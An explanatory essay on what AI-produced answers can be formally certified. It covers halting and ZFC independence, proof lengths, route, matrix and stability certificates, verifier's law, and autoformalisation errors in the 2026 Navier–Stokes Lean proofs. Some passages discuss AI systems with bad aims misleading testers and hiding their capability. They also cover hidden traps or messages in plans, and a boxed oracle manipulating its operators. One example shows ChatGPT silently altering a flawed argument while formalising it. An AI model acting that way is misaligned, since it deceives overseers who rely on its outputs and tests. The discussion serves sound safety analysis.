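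*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) constructs a specific Turing machine whose behavior cannot be proved from ZFC, the axioms of set theory on which most modern mathematics rests. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite table of rules. The number of "states" in the table measures the machine's size. The construction starts from a machine that derives every consequence of ZFC and halts if it reaches 0 = 1.

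1. The machine runs forever exactly when ZFC is consistent, that is, free of contradictions.
2. Gödel proved that if ZFC is consistent, ZFC cannot prove that it is.
3. So if ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever and ZFC cannot prove it.

They estimated that writing that machine directly would take millions of states, so they instead used a statement about graphs by the mathematician Harvey Friedman which, if true, implies that ZFC is consistent. Aaronson announced a machine with 7,918 states in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, and the paper gives 7,910. The claim that the machine runs forever assumes that a theory stronger than ZFC is consistent. It also relies on a result of Friedman's that has no published proof, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*.

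Later machines went back to searching for a contradiction directly and were much smaller. Stefan O'Rear reached 748 states in the same month. In October 2026 Vladimir Reshetnikov reached 215, with a formal verification in Rocq that he wrote with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Mathematicians have settled how every machine with up to five states behaves. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that a mostly amateur team completed the five-state case in 2024. The smallest machine whose behavior ZFC cannot settle therefore has between 6 and 215 states, and Aaronson has conjectured that it has at most 20.

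If people added the consistency of ZFC as an axiom, they could easily prove that the machines searching for a contradiction in ZFC never halt. But they would have to accept the new axiom to accept the answer, and the larger system would still have unprovable truths. Few engineers will ever ask about such a machine, but 215 states is small enough to suggest that a program need not be very complicated for the usual axioms to be unable to settle whether it halts.

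### Short statements with enormous proofs

Other true statements have proofs that nobody could ever write down. Consider this sentence, where Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros:

"This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex of symbols."

One can construct a sentence which states that it has no proof in Peano arithmetic shorter than a googolplex of symbols. If it had such a proof, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic could also prove its negation, because it can confirm by calculation that a particular text is a proof. A consistent system cannot prove both, so if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true and has no proof that short. Peano arithmetic can still prove it by checking every text with fewer than a googolplex of symbols and confirming that none is a proof of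 it. Anyone who also assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent can prove the sentence in a few lines, using the argument above.

Arithmetic comes in a series of stronger and stronger versions. The first deals with numbers, the next also with sets of numbers, the next also with sets of such sets, and so on. Gödel stated in 1936 that each version has theorems whose proofs become so much shorter in the next version that no computable function bounds the difference (Buss 2021, *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*). He measured length by the number of steps and never supplied a proof. Other mathematicians later proved the claim for the number of symbols, and Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof for the number of steps.

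Unlike the googolplex sentence, which looks like a trick because it is about itself, Friedman's examples are about ordinary finite objects. One concerns sequences of trees (branching diagrams) and whether an early tree must fit inside a later one. The shortest proof of this statement in Peano arithmetic is at least as long as a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below, but it has a short proof in arithmetic that includes sets of numbers.

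Allowing an oracle only a short list of axioms leaves less to trust, but it can put a true answer out of reach because the proof would not fit in any computer. Stronger axioms can shorten the proof, but they enlarge the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for an accepted answer to be right.

### Is checking really easier than finding?

Even where a short proof exists, the prover still has to find it. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Buss reproduces, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. He thought it quite possible that the number of steps grows only in proportion to n or n². If so, a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

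If Gödel's hope were right, NP would equal P, the class of questions that a program can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. Cook reports that most complexity theorists believe the classes differ, partly because decades of effort have produced no fast method for any NP-complete problem. People often conclude from this that checking an answer is easier in general than finding one, and they rely on that conclusion when they propose delegating work to powerful AI systems.

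John Wentworth, a researcher in AI safety, objects that the conclusion doesn't follow. NP consists by definition of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP differ, then among problems that are easy to check, some are harder to solve than to check, and this tells us nothing about the rest. He offers a counterexample:

- To generate a program that halts, write one that prints "hello" and stops.
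- To verify that a given program halts, one would need a method that works for any program, and Turing proved that there isn't one.

One answer is that Wentworth's example changes the meaning of "generate". In the usual comparison, the prover and the checker face the same question, but here the generator invents a question whose answer it already knows. Someone can do the same by multiplying two secret primes, since the factors are hard to find from the product alone. But the generator has the factors and could hand them over. Similarly, a prover that must supply evidence would have to send the program with a proof that it halts, for the checker to read.

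Another commenter argued that, for a fixed question, checking can never be harder than finding, because the checker can ignore the certificate and run whatever algorithm finds the answer. This is mathematically correct, but it assumes that people know the algorithm is right. Rerunning an untrusted prover would not verify its answer.

A more practical reply is to reject doubtful cases and ask again. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches high and get one that is 6.0000001 inches high, you can ask for a taller pile instead of measuring more precisely. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and get one that searches Peano arithmetic for a contradiction, you can reject it and ask for another.

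Wentworth replied that an adversary will pick the hard cases, looking for answers that fool the checker and the people behind it, and that such answers won't look doubtful. His critic thought a second system could then point out the trick. It is very hard to tell whether software has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm a flaw once someone has shown where it is. The critic had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once they were explained. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice the counterexamples even if they were common. He also cited juries, which hear each lawyer attack the other's case and still often get it wrong.

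Their dispute is mainly about human judges. A formal checker doesn't have to judge whether a case looks doubtful, because it rejects everything without a valid proof. If an adversary chooses a program nobody can analyse, the checker rejects its answer. The advice to ask again therefore works well for formal evidence, although some good answers are lost. The critic's point about flaws is weaker, since a demonstrated flaw certifies only that a flaw exists, and people who want to use the software need to know that none does. The claim that no flaw exists resembles those in coNP. Another commenter similarly observed that showing someone a plan does not make it easy to verify that it contains no hidden message.

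People can sometimes avoid a claim that is hard to prove by restricting what the prover may submit. Necula and Lee let packet filters jump only forwards, which guarantees that they halt. Many websites accept a simpler notation from users instead of raw HTML, because harmful code is hard to detect in HTML. Such restrictions work when any suitable answer will do. They don't help someone who asks whether the software already running a power station can ever crash, unless that software can be replaced.

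## Which practically valuable questions can be certified

Delivery companies want short routes, engineers want stable machines, and software firms want to find flaws before attackers do. In each case, a prover can supply evidence that a simple program can check. The evidence usually supports a narrower claim than the customer had in mind, and the amount of computation needed to check it varies widely.

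### Routes and schedules

A van has to visit A, B, C and D and return to its starting point. The road distances in kilometres are AB 3, BC 4, CD 5, DA 6, AC 5 and BD 7. The prover proposes the route A–B–C–D–A, and adding its four distances confirms that it is 18 kilometres long.

To show that no route is much better, the prover adds a lower bound. Any round trip uses two roads at each place. Adding up the lengths of these pairs counts every road twice, once at each end, so the trip's length is half the total. The two shortest roads add up to 8 at A, 7 at B, 9 at C and 11 at D, which makes 35, so every route is at least 17.5 kilometres long. The proposed route is therefore at most half a kilometre longer than the best, and since all the distances here are whole numbers, no route is shorter.

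With hundreds of stops this bound is too weak. Solvers prove better bounds by splitting the problem into cases, as the workshop's whole-number plans required. Checking that a plan obeys the constraints stays easy, but *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) notes that checking optimality means going through many of those cases again without the solver. SCIP, a widely used solver, can write all the cases to a file. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) reports that writing and checking this file takes no longer than solving the problem. The file format cannot yet express "presolving", the stage in which SCIP simplifies the problem, so the proof starts only after that stage. Users can check the final plan against the original constraints, but they have to trust the simplification when SCIP reports that no better plan exists.

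Real deliveries also have time windows, and travel times that depend on the hour. *The Time-Dependent Traveling Salesman Problem with Loose Time Windows* (2026) proves a route optimal by considering every faster route in a looser family, where the van may visit some customers more than once. If no weighted mixture of these routes, with weights adding up to at most 1, covers every customer, then no genuine faster route exists, because such a route would be a mixture by itself, with weight 1. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) adapts a standard search algorithm to produce comparable certificates for sequences of actions, such as a robot's moves in a warehouse. These certificates can also show that a task is impossible.

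*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) used checking of this kind on problems that ask for the cheapest set of items that includes at least one from each of many lists. The proofs exposed nine occasions, on four problems, when the leading commercial solver Gurobi wrongly claimed to have found the optimum. Writing the proofs added a median of 10.7 per cent to the running time, but checking them took a median of nearly six times as long as solving. Checking therefore saves no work, but it means the answer no longer depends on a large and complicated solver.

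Some fields still publish records without a way to check them or a proof that they are optimal. In *The Refutation Gap*, Pandey (2026) examined circuits for one step of AES, the standard encryption method. Since 2001 researchers have cut the best known circuit from 108 gates to 88, and according to a two-page note, OpenAI's models helped reach 88. The note gives no lower bound and no procedure for verifying the circuit. The only known lower bound is 32, from simple counting, so the true minimum could be anywhere from 32 to 88. For much smaller circuits, Pandey certified 121 claims of optimality. Running a circuit to check it took microseconds, but checking a proof that no smaller one exists took a median of 1.9 times as long as solving, and the largest proof filled 301 megabytes.

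All these certificates concern a numerical model, so a van's provably shortest route may still include a bridge that closed last week. *RPX* (2026) certifies that an AI system's rewritten version of such a model has the right relation to the original. It leaves the translation from a plain-language description into a model to separate validation.

### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, in engineering, graphics and neural networks. The school method takes 8 multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use 7. The top-right entry of the product, for example, should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen adds two of his seven products instead:

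a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) + (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂

When you expand the brackets, the two a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, leaving the right answer. The saving comes from using most of the seven products in more than one entry.

Strassen's method can multiply two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64 by treating each matrix as a 2×2 grid of blocks, then using the method again to multiply the blocks. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had found a scheme that needs only 48 for matrices of complex numbers. In AlphaEvolve, language models propose programs, an automatic scorer rates them, and the best become the starting point for further proposals.

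The certificate is the scheme itself, a list of 48 products and instructions for combining them. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) gives the equations that a correct scheme must satisfy. There is one equation for each choice of six indices from 1 to 4, so a checker has 4⁶ = 4,096 equations to test, with 48 terms in each. The test takes fewer than 400,000 multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second, and shows whether the scheme is correct for every pair of 4×4 matrices.

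Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic soon improved on AlphaEvolve's scheme in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). They converted its coefficients to fractions, so that it works in any arithmetic where one can halve a number, and embedded a checking program in the paper's PDF. They also noted that Igor Kaporin had announced a 48-multiplication scheme in 2024. Moran and colleagues proved that the standard transformations can't turn Kaporin's scheme into one with real coefficients, or AlphaEvolve's into one with whole-number coefficients.

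The check does not show that 48 multiplications is the minimum. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, a scheme with 47 has existed since 2022. The check also doesn't count additions. The fraction version at first needed 315 additions and other minor operations. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduces these to 204. Based on the dominant terms of the operation counts, the scheme with 315 does less arithmetic than the usual form of Strassen's method only for matrices with more than about 10¹⁷ rows. With 204, the threshold falls to about a million rows, and other variants lower it further.

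The check also doesn't cover rounding error, because it uses exact arithmetic and computers mostly don't. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) compares schemes that pass the same test. For matrices with n rows, one bound on the rounding error grows like n^2.628 for the 2025 version and n^2.335 for the new one.

### Machines that settle

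An engineer who designs a controller for a drone or a chemical plant wants to know that the system will return to its intended state after any disturbance. Simulating a thousand disturbances leaves infinitely many untested. In the 1890s the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to cover them all with one function. The function is zero at the intended state and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far from that state, and always falls as the system moves. A system with such a function returns to its intended state, as a marble in a bowl with friction settles at the bottom.

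Suppose x and y measure how far a machine is from its intended state in two respects. Its controller makes x change at the rate −2x − y and y at the rate −x − y. The prover offers the function V = x² + y², and the checker works out how fast V changes:

1. The rate for V is 2x times the rate for x, plus 2y times the rate for y.
2. That equals 2x(−2x − y) + 2y(−x − y), or −2(2x² + 2xy + y²).
3. The prover supplies the identity 2x² + 2xy + y² = (x + y)² + x², which the checker confirms by expanding it.
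4. Squares are never negative, and both are zero only when x and y are zero. So V falls until the machine settles, wherever it started.

The certificate includes the squares because expanding them is routine, while deciding whether a long polynomial can ever be negative is hard. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) extends this technique to machines controlled by a neural network.

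Nobody has a general method for finding Lyapunov functions. In *Global Lyapunov functions*, Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to propose them. They made training examples by choosing random solutions and then building problems that those solutions solve, much as multiplying two secret primes gives a hard problem with a known answer. The transformers did better than existing algorithms and people on polynomial systems, and found new functions for some other systems.

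A stability proof applies only to the equations, and a worn bearing or a delayed sensor can make a real machine depart from them.

### Software flaws

Suppose a program averages two numbers by adding them and halving the sum, and stores whole numbers as signed 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If both numbers are 2,000,000,000, the sum is too large to store, and on most machines the program returns −147,483,648. Those two inputs certify the flaw because running the program on them once confirms it, provided that the test can recognise a wrong result.

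A flaw that an AI system finds in this way is real, and the owner can repair it, but an attacker could use the same input to exploit it. Other flaws may remain.

### Questions nobody knows how to certify

Suppose people ask an oracle whether a currency will collapse within a year. No data available today would let them check the answer quickly. A year later they would know whether the currency had collapsed, but if the oracle had put the chance at 70 per cent, they would need a long record of its forecasts to judge whether its percentages were reliable. Even then, a hostile oracle could build up an excellent record and lie once on an important question.

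Medical claims are slow to test because effects can take years to appear. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose and years to test. A five-year drug trial cannot reveal a harm that appears after twenty years. It is even harder to test whether a policy is wise, because nobody can observe the same country without the policy, and people disagree about which results they prefer.

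An AI system's aims may be the most important item in this group. Yudkowsky discusses them in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that current training methods act on a system's outward behaviour and that nobody has a general way to verify what is inside. A capable system could choose its behaviour to mislead its testers, even about how capable it is, so a system with bad aims could still behave well under test.

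| Question | Evidence a prover can supply | Cost of checking | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the best route or schedule? | The plan and a proof of a lower bound | Trivial for the plan; for the bound, from less than the solving time to several times more | Whether the model matches the roads and the customers |
| Can 48 multiplications do the job? | The list of 48 products | 4,096 equations | Whether fewer would do, total running time, rounding error |
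| Will this machine always settle? | A Lyapunov function and a sum of squares | Expanding a formula | Whether the equations describe the machine |
| Does this program have a flaw? | An input that makes it fail | One run | Any other flaws |
| Will this event happen? | None, only a record of past forecasts | A wait until the event | Whether the stated odds were right |
| Is this drug safe for decades? | None, only trial results so far | Years of trials | Rare and late harms |
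| Is this policy wise? | None, only arguments and precedents | No test settles it | What would have happened otherwise, and which results are better |
| Are this AI system's aims good? | None, only its behaviour under test | No amount of testing is known to be enough | What it would do when it no longer expects a test |

A prover can certify a conditional version of nearly any forecast, namely that the event follows from a stated model and today's data. Such a proof strongly supports an eclipse forecast, because astronomers have tested their model for centuries. A proof that a currency collapses in some economic model supports the forecast only as far as the model is reliable.

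### Verifier's law

Wei proposes what he calls verifier's law, that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He names five conditions that make a task verifiable in this sense:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
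- The check can rank solutions and not merely accept or reject them.

Training adjusts a network after its attempts are scored, so quick scoring allows more adjustments and accurate scoring makes each one more useful. AlphaEvolve is Wei's main example. He expects that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

In 2026, work with AI systems produced the 88-gate circuit, the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and the 215-state machine with its Rocq proof, all on tasks that a program can check. But fast checking helps any method that makes many guesses, whether or not it learns. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026), for example, reports a new scheme for multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×10 matrix, found by a search that makes small changes to existing schemes. The new scheme needs fewer multiplications than Strassen's method would.

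Factoring does not fit the law easily. It meets the first four conditions, yet nobody is known to have factored the product of two 1000-digit primes, with or without AI. Wei's fifth condition suggests why. Someone who tries 81 as a divisor of 8051 learns that it fails, but not that it is close to the factor 83. One could also reply that the problem isn't really solvable, but then the law's prediction risks becoming true by definition.

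The law is also hard to test on the other half of the table. Wei observes that virtually all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions. Rapid progress on them therefore partly reflects what people can measure. If AI systems had become much better at advising governments, these benchmarks would not show it.

If the law holds even roughly, it favors a proof-demanding oracle, since provers should become strong first at questions whose answers people can check. The proposal's critics dispute whether those are the questions that matter most.

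### The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle

Yudkowsky's extreme design reports only whether it has found a proof in standard set theory. It is named after Ernst Zermelo and Abraham Fraenkel, who developed that theory. Yudkowsky arrives at it through an imagined conversation in which Alice thinks an AI system that only answers questions must be safe, and restricts it further each time Bob finds a way for it to do harm.

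She puts the system in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, and Bob replies that it could manipulate the people at the other end. She limits its answers to a few bits and fixes when they arrive. She then proposes asking it which of two policies gives people a better chance of surviving AI, but Bob points out that a hostile system could use even that choice to steer the future towards another hostile system. Finally, she lets it submit only proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A verifier outputs 0 or 1, and then thermite destroys the system.

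Bob agrees that this might work but objects that it is now useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers, and says the oracle could advance mathematics by two hundred years. Bob replies that MIRI's AI researchers almost never have an exact theorem that lacks only a proof, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. He says the oracle might advance some fields by decades, but would have advanced theirs by only a week or a month. When Alice proposes that the oracle suggest theorems as well, Bob fears that it could hide a trap in the framework it recommends.

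The argument is convincing for research where the questions are not yet known. It is weaker for the upper half of the table, where people already know what they want to ask. A logistics firm, for example, knows to ask whether there is a shorter route, and a series of yes-or-no answers can determine the route itself, just as seven of them located the divisor 83. Bob could correctly reply that no shorter route will protect anyone from a hostile superintelligence, so the dispute is about what the oracle is for.

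### Whether people can check a decisive answer

Yudkowsky's 2022 list contains a more general version of Bob's objection. He calls an act pivotal if it changes the world's prospects decisively, for instance by preventing everyone else from building a dangerous AI system. He claims there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and that would make the world safe once people had checked it. His reasoning runs as follows:

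1. People can't carry out such an act now, so the plan must rely on things the AI system knows and they don't.
2. Without that knowledge, they can't work out everything the plan would do.
3. If they could foresee all its effects, the system would be weaker than people in that field, and so unable to produce a decisive plan.

He compares this to showing thirteenth-century people a correct design for an air conditioner. They still wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold.

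Some critics reply that in research and development people routinely judge what they could not have made. Buyers test a graphics chip without being able to design one, and physicists recognise a good theory far more often than they invent one. That is true of chips whose makers want them to work. People are worse at spotting a subtle flaw: mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. (A proof assistant would have rejected it at once.)

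A formal checker weakens the second step of Yudkowsky's argument, because people only need to state what they want, not follow the reasoning. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* relies on this and rates what an oracle restricted to checkable answers might achieve.

- Proving theorems, designing software and hardware to a specification, finding software flaws and breaking codes are "pretty clearly possible" but probably not pivotal.
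- Finding better designs for AI systems is probably possible but not pivotal.
- Designing AI systems that people can understand may or may not be possible, and might be pivotal.
- Designing molecular machines would clearly be pivotal, but it is unclear whether anyone could specify them.

These ratings support much of Yudkowsky's point, since none of the items is both clearly possible and clearly decisive. In molecular design, for example, the laws of chemistry are mathematical, so people might specify a device that puts a given atom in a given place, and a program could test a proposed design against those laws. But the device would also need to be harmless outside the laboratory, and that requirement lacks a definition, as does the safety of molecules in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan.

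Yudkowsky's argument is strongest if safety depends on one decisive act. ARIA's revised programme is based instead on the view that many certified components, such as firewalls for power grids, can together make a society hard to attack. Bob mocks Alice's hopes for mathematics as adding one more thing to a big pool. Anyone who thinks safety will come from many such additions has good reason to want the oracle.

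## Turning an intended question into a formal statement

A question must be written in a formal language before a checker can test a proof of the answer. The checker tests the proof against the formal statement and never compares that statement with the original question. A statement is faithful if it means the same as the intended question, but an unfaithful statement can still have a valid proof. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants Lean to confirm that there are infinitely many odd numbers but mistakenly writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean accepts a proof of that statement because there are infinitely many primes too.

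A formal statement that is easier than the intended question does more damage than one that is false or harder, because people receive an accepted proof and think they have their answer. When the statement is false or harder, the prover usually returns nothing and people lose time.

### Three common traps

Suppose people ask whether two different numbers can have a difference of zero. The answer is no, but Lean accepts this:

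```
theorem difference_zero :
    ∃ a b : Nat, a ≠ b ∧ a - b = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 5, by decide, rfl⟩
```

Lean's natural numbers (`Nat`) have no negatives, so subtraction on them stops at zero and 3 − 5 is 0. With `Int`, the type of whole numbers that includes negatives, the difference is −2, and Lean rejects the proof.

The next question is whether any fraction has zero as its reciprocal. Again the answer should be no.

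```
theorem zero_reciprocal :
    ∃ x : ℚ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

Here `ℚ` stands for the fractions, and `by simp` tells Lean to simplify using rules it knows. In Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, one of those rules is that anything divided by zero is zero. The designers chose that value so that users can write x / y without first proving that y isn't zero. This causes no contradiction, because the theorem that x / x = 1 requires x ≠ 0. Anyone who leaves that condition out of a question may get an answer that depends on the convention.

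The last trap is a set of conditions that nothing can meet.

```
theorem no_such_n (n : Nat)
    (h₁ : n < 5) (h₂ : 5 < n) : 83 * 97 = 8053 := by
  omega
```

The theorem claims that 83 × 97 = 8053 whenever n is both less than 5 and greater than 5. No number is both, so the claim can't fail, and `omega`, Lean's routine for simple arithmetic, finds the contradiction. In real statements the contradiction is harder to see, because one condition may be hidden in a definition several files away. Limiting the axioms a prover may use doesn't help, because the contradiction is in the statement and the proof uses only the usual axioms.

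People make these mistakes by accident, but a hostile prover that helped write the statement could make them on purpose.

### How often formal statements are wrong

The miniF2F collection contains 488 mathematics problems, mostly from school competitions, with formal versions that researchers use to compare AI provers. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh compared the Lean versions with the originals and found errors or simplifications in more than half of the problems.

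They also had AI systems read each problem, translate it into Lean and prove it, and gave credit only if the theorem matched the original problem. Researchers had reported success rates of 97 per cent for translation and 69 per cent for proof, which suggest about 67 per cent for the two steps together. The best combination succeeded on about 36 per cent of problems.

Translating whole books can go much worse. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the result. One could not find a single accurate statement in a book where Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements. Another found that the proofs in the algebraic geometry book covered exactly what Mathlib already contained. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness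 mainly with other AI systems.

Formal statements of open problems are especially prone to undetected errors, because people often discover that a statement is wrong only when they try to prove it. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection consists largely of Lean statements that nobody has proved. Its maintainers acknowledge that errors can occur, and rely on human review and on AlphaProof, DeepMind's AI prover, to find them.

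Late in 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version, written in Lean, of problem 124 from a website that lists questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of certain bases, using each power at most once. The Lean version let each base contribute a 1, its zeroth power. The 1996 paper that introduced the problem excludes these 1s, which makes it much harder. Erdős left out this restriction when he later repeated the problem, so the Lean statement matched his later wording but not the problem that interested people.

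Answers written without Lean can also miss the intended question. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) reports on 200 answers that an AI system gave to Erdős problems in ordinary mathematical language. Human graders judged 63 technically correct, but only 13 of these answered the question Erdős meant.

### The Navier–Stokes theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them for aircraft design and weather forecasting. Mathematicians want to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements:

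- **A:** In a fluid that fills all of space with no outside force, smooth motion always stays smooth.
- **B:** The same is true of a fluid whose motion repeats periodically in space.
- **C:** In a fluid that fills all of space, some smooth starting motion and smooth outside force allow no smooth solution with bounded energy for all time.
- **D:** Some smooth periodic starting motion and force allow no smooth solution for all time.

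A and C could both be true, because C allows an outside force and A does not. Proving C would settle the prize problem but leave open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. So the official wording differs from the question many people have in mind, even before anyone translates it into Lean.

An early translation had another fault. It stated that a single starting motion either stays smooth or breaks down, which is true of every motion by logic alone if "breaks down" just means "does not stay smooth". Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, objected to this version in a discussion archived by the Lean community (2025). In January 2026 someone claimed a solution to the prize problem, and it may have used a statement from the same collection, according to another discussion archived by the Lean community (2026).

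On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof of C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents, all copies of an unreleased model, that worked in parallel and exchanged messages. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others. After its agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group found its proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, having sent 2.7 million messages.

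The proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth force. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches long and thin. It shrinks as it speeds up, so its total energy stays bounded. The forces inside the fluid grow without limit but almost cancel, so the outside force can stay smooth.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model at the time, then spent another 17 hours producing and verifying a Lean proof. OpenAI's public code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes two theorems that hold for every positive viscosity, one for all of space and one for the periodic case, and matches them to C and D. OpenAI also published a 166-page paper for human readers and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

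Anyone can run Lean on the code to check that the proofs are valid, but people have to read the definitions of a fluid, a smooth force and bounded energy to judge whether they are the right ones. On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* stressed that nobody had independently verified the proof and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. By 19 October, several research groups were working through the paper and the code, according to The Irish Times' *Who was George Gabriel Stokes?* (2026). Anders Hansen of Cambridge, the most prominent critic of the Lean translation, thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach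 to mathematics does not add up*.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced the stronger result that a fluid can break down with no outside force. According to their repository, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they have not yet released. By late November, nobody outside the team had reported checking that their formal statement matches the real problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*.

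As of December 2026, OpenAI's formal theorem stands, and the published objections concern the accompanying paper. The stronger theorem has not yet had an outside check.

### Two proofs of one theorem

The mathematical consultant John D. Cook (2026) makes the natural assumption that the Lean proof certifies the paper when he estimates what GPT-6 Astra achieved in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. He starts from a 2005 estimate that a person needs 40 hours to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook, and assumes that a page of a research paper takes 20 times as long. This gives 132,800 hours for 166 pages, which he compares with Astra's 17 hours, a comparison that assumes Astra translated the paper.

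Bastounis and colleagues, in a paper that appeared in early October, showed that in places it did not. They distinguish two tasks that both go by the name of autoformalisation:

- **Proving a theorem:** People supply a correct formal statement and an argument in ordinary language. The AI system succeeds if it produces any Lean proof of the statement that uses no placeholders or extra axioms.
- **Translating a text:** The AI system must carry every definition, statement and step of reasoning into Lean with its meaning intact. If the reasoning changes, it has failed, even if Lean accepts the result.

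In one of their tests, they gave ChatGPT a flawed argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this product is −1 and the expression is 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

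Their main example from the Navier–Stokes proof is equation (8.19) of OpenAI's paper. It concerns a smooth function F on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined. N takes the rate of change of a function in a fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes N. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches in size. The two versions of the estimate are:

- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
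- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. To control m derivatives of the result, the paper needs four more derivatives of F than that, and the Lean proof needs five. The paper gets four as follows:

1. Split F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, whose frequency grows with the length |k| of the pair.
2. If m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the size of each wave is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4).
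3. Undoing N can enlarge a wave by a factor of up to a constant times 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by about |k|^m.
4. Each wave is now at most a constant times (1 + |k|)⁻³. The sum over all pairs k is finite, because in two dimensions any power beyond 2 is enough.

Like the paper, the Lean proof allows for m + 1 lost powers, but it then applies a general result that uses four more powers to make the sum finite, instead of the paper's three, for a total of m + 5. The resulting estimate is true but weaker, and it doesn't certify (8.19). The functions have derivatives of every order, so requiring one more derivative need not harm the final theorem, and Lean has checked that the rest of its own proof works with the weaker estimate.

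Equation (10.19), a bound used to show that two solutions must be the same, differs more. The paper's bound depends on one measure of the size of the difference between the solutions, while Lean's also depends on how sharply that difference varies in space. The Lean proof uses a different argument, and the paper's bound cannot be recovered from Lean's by substituting one measure for the other.

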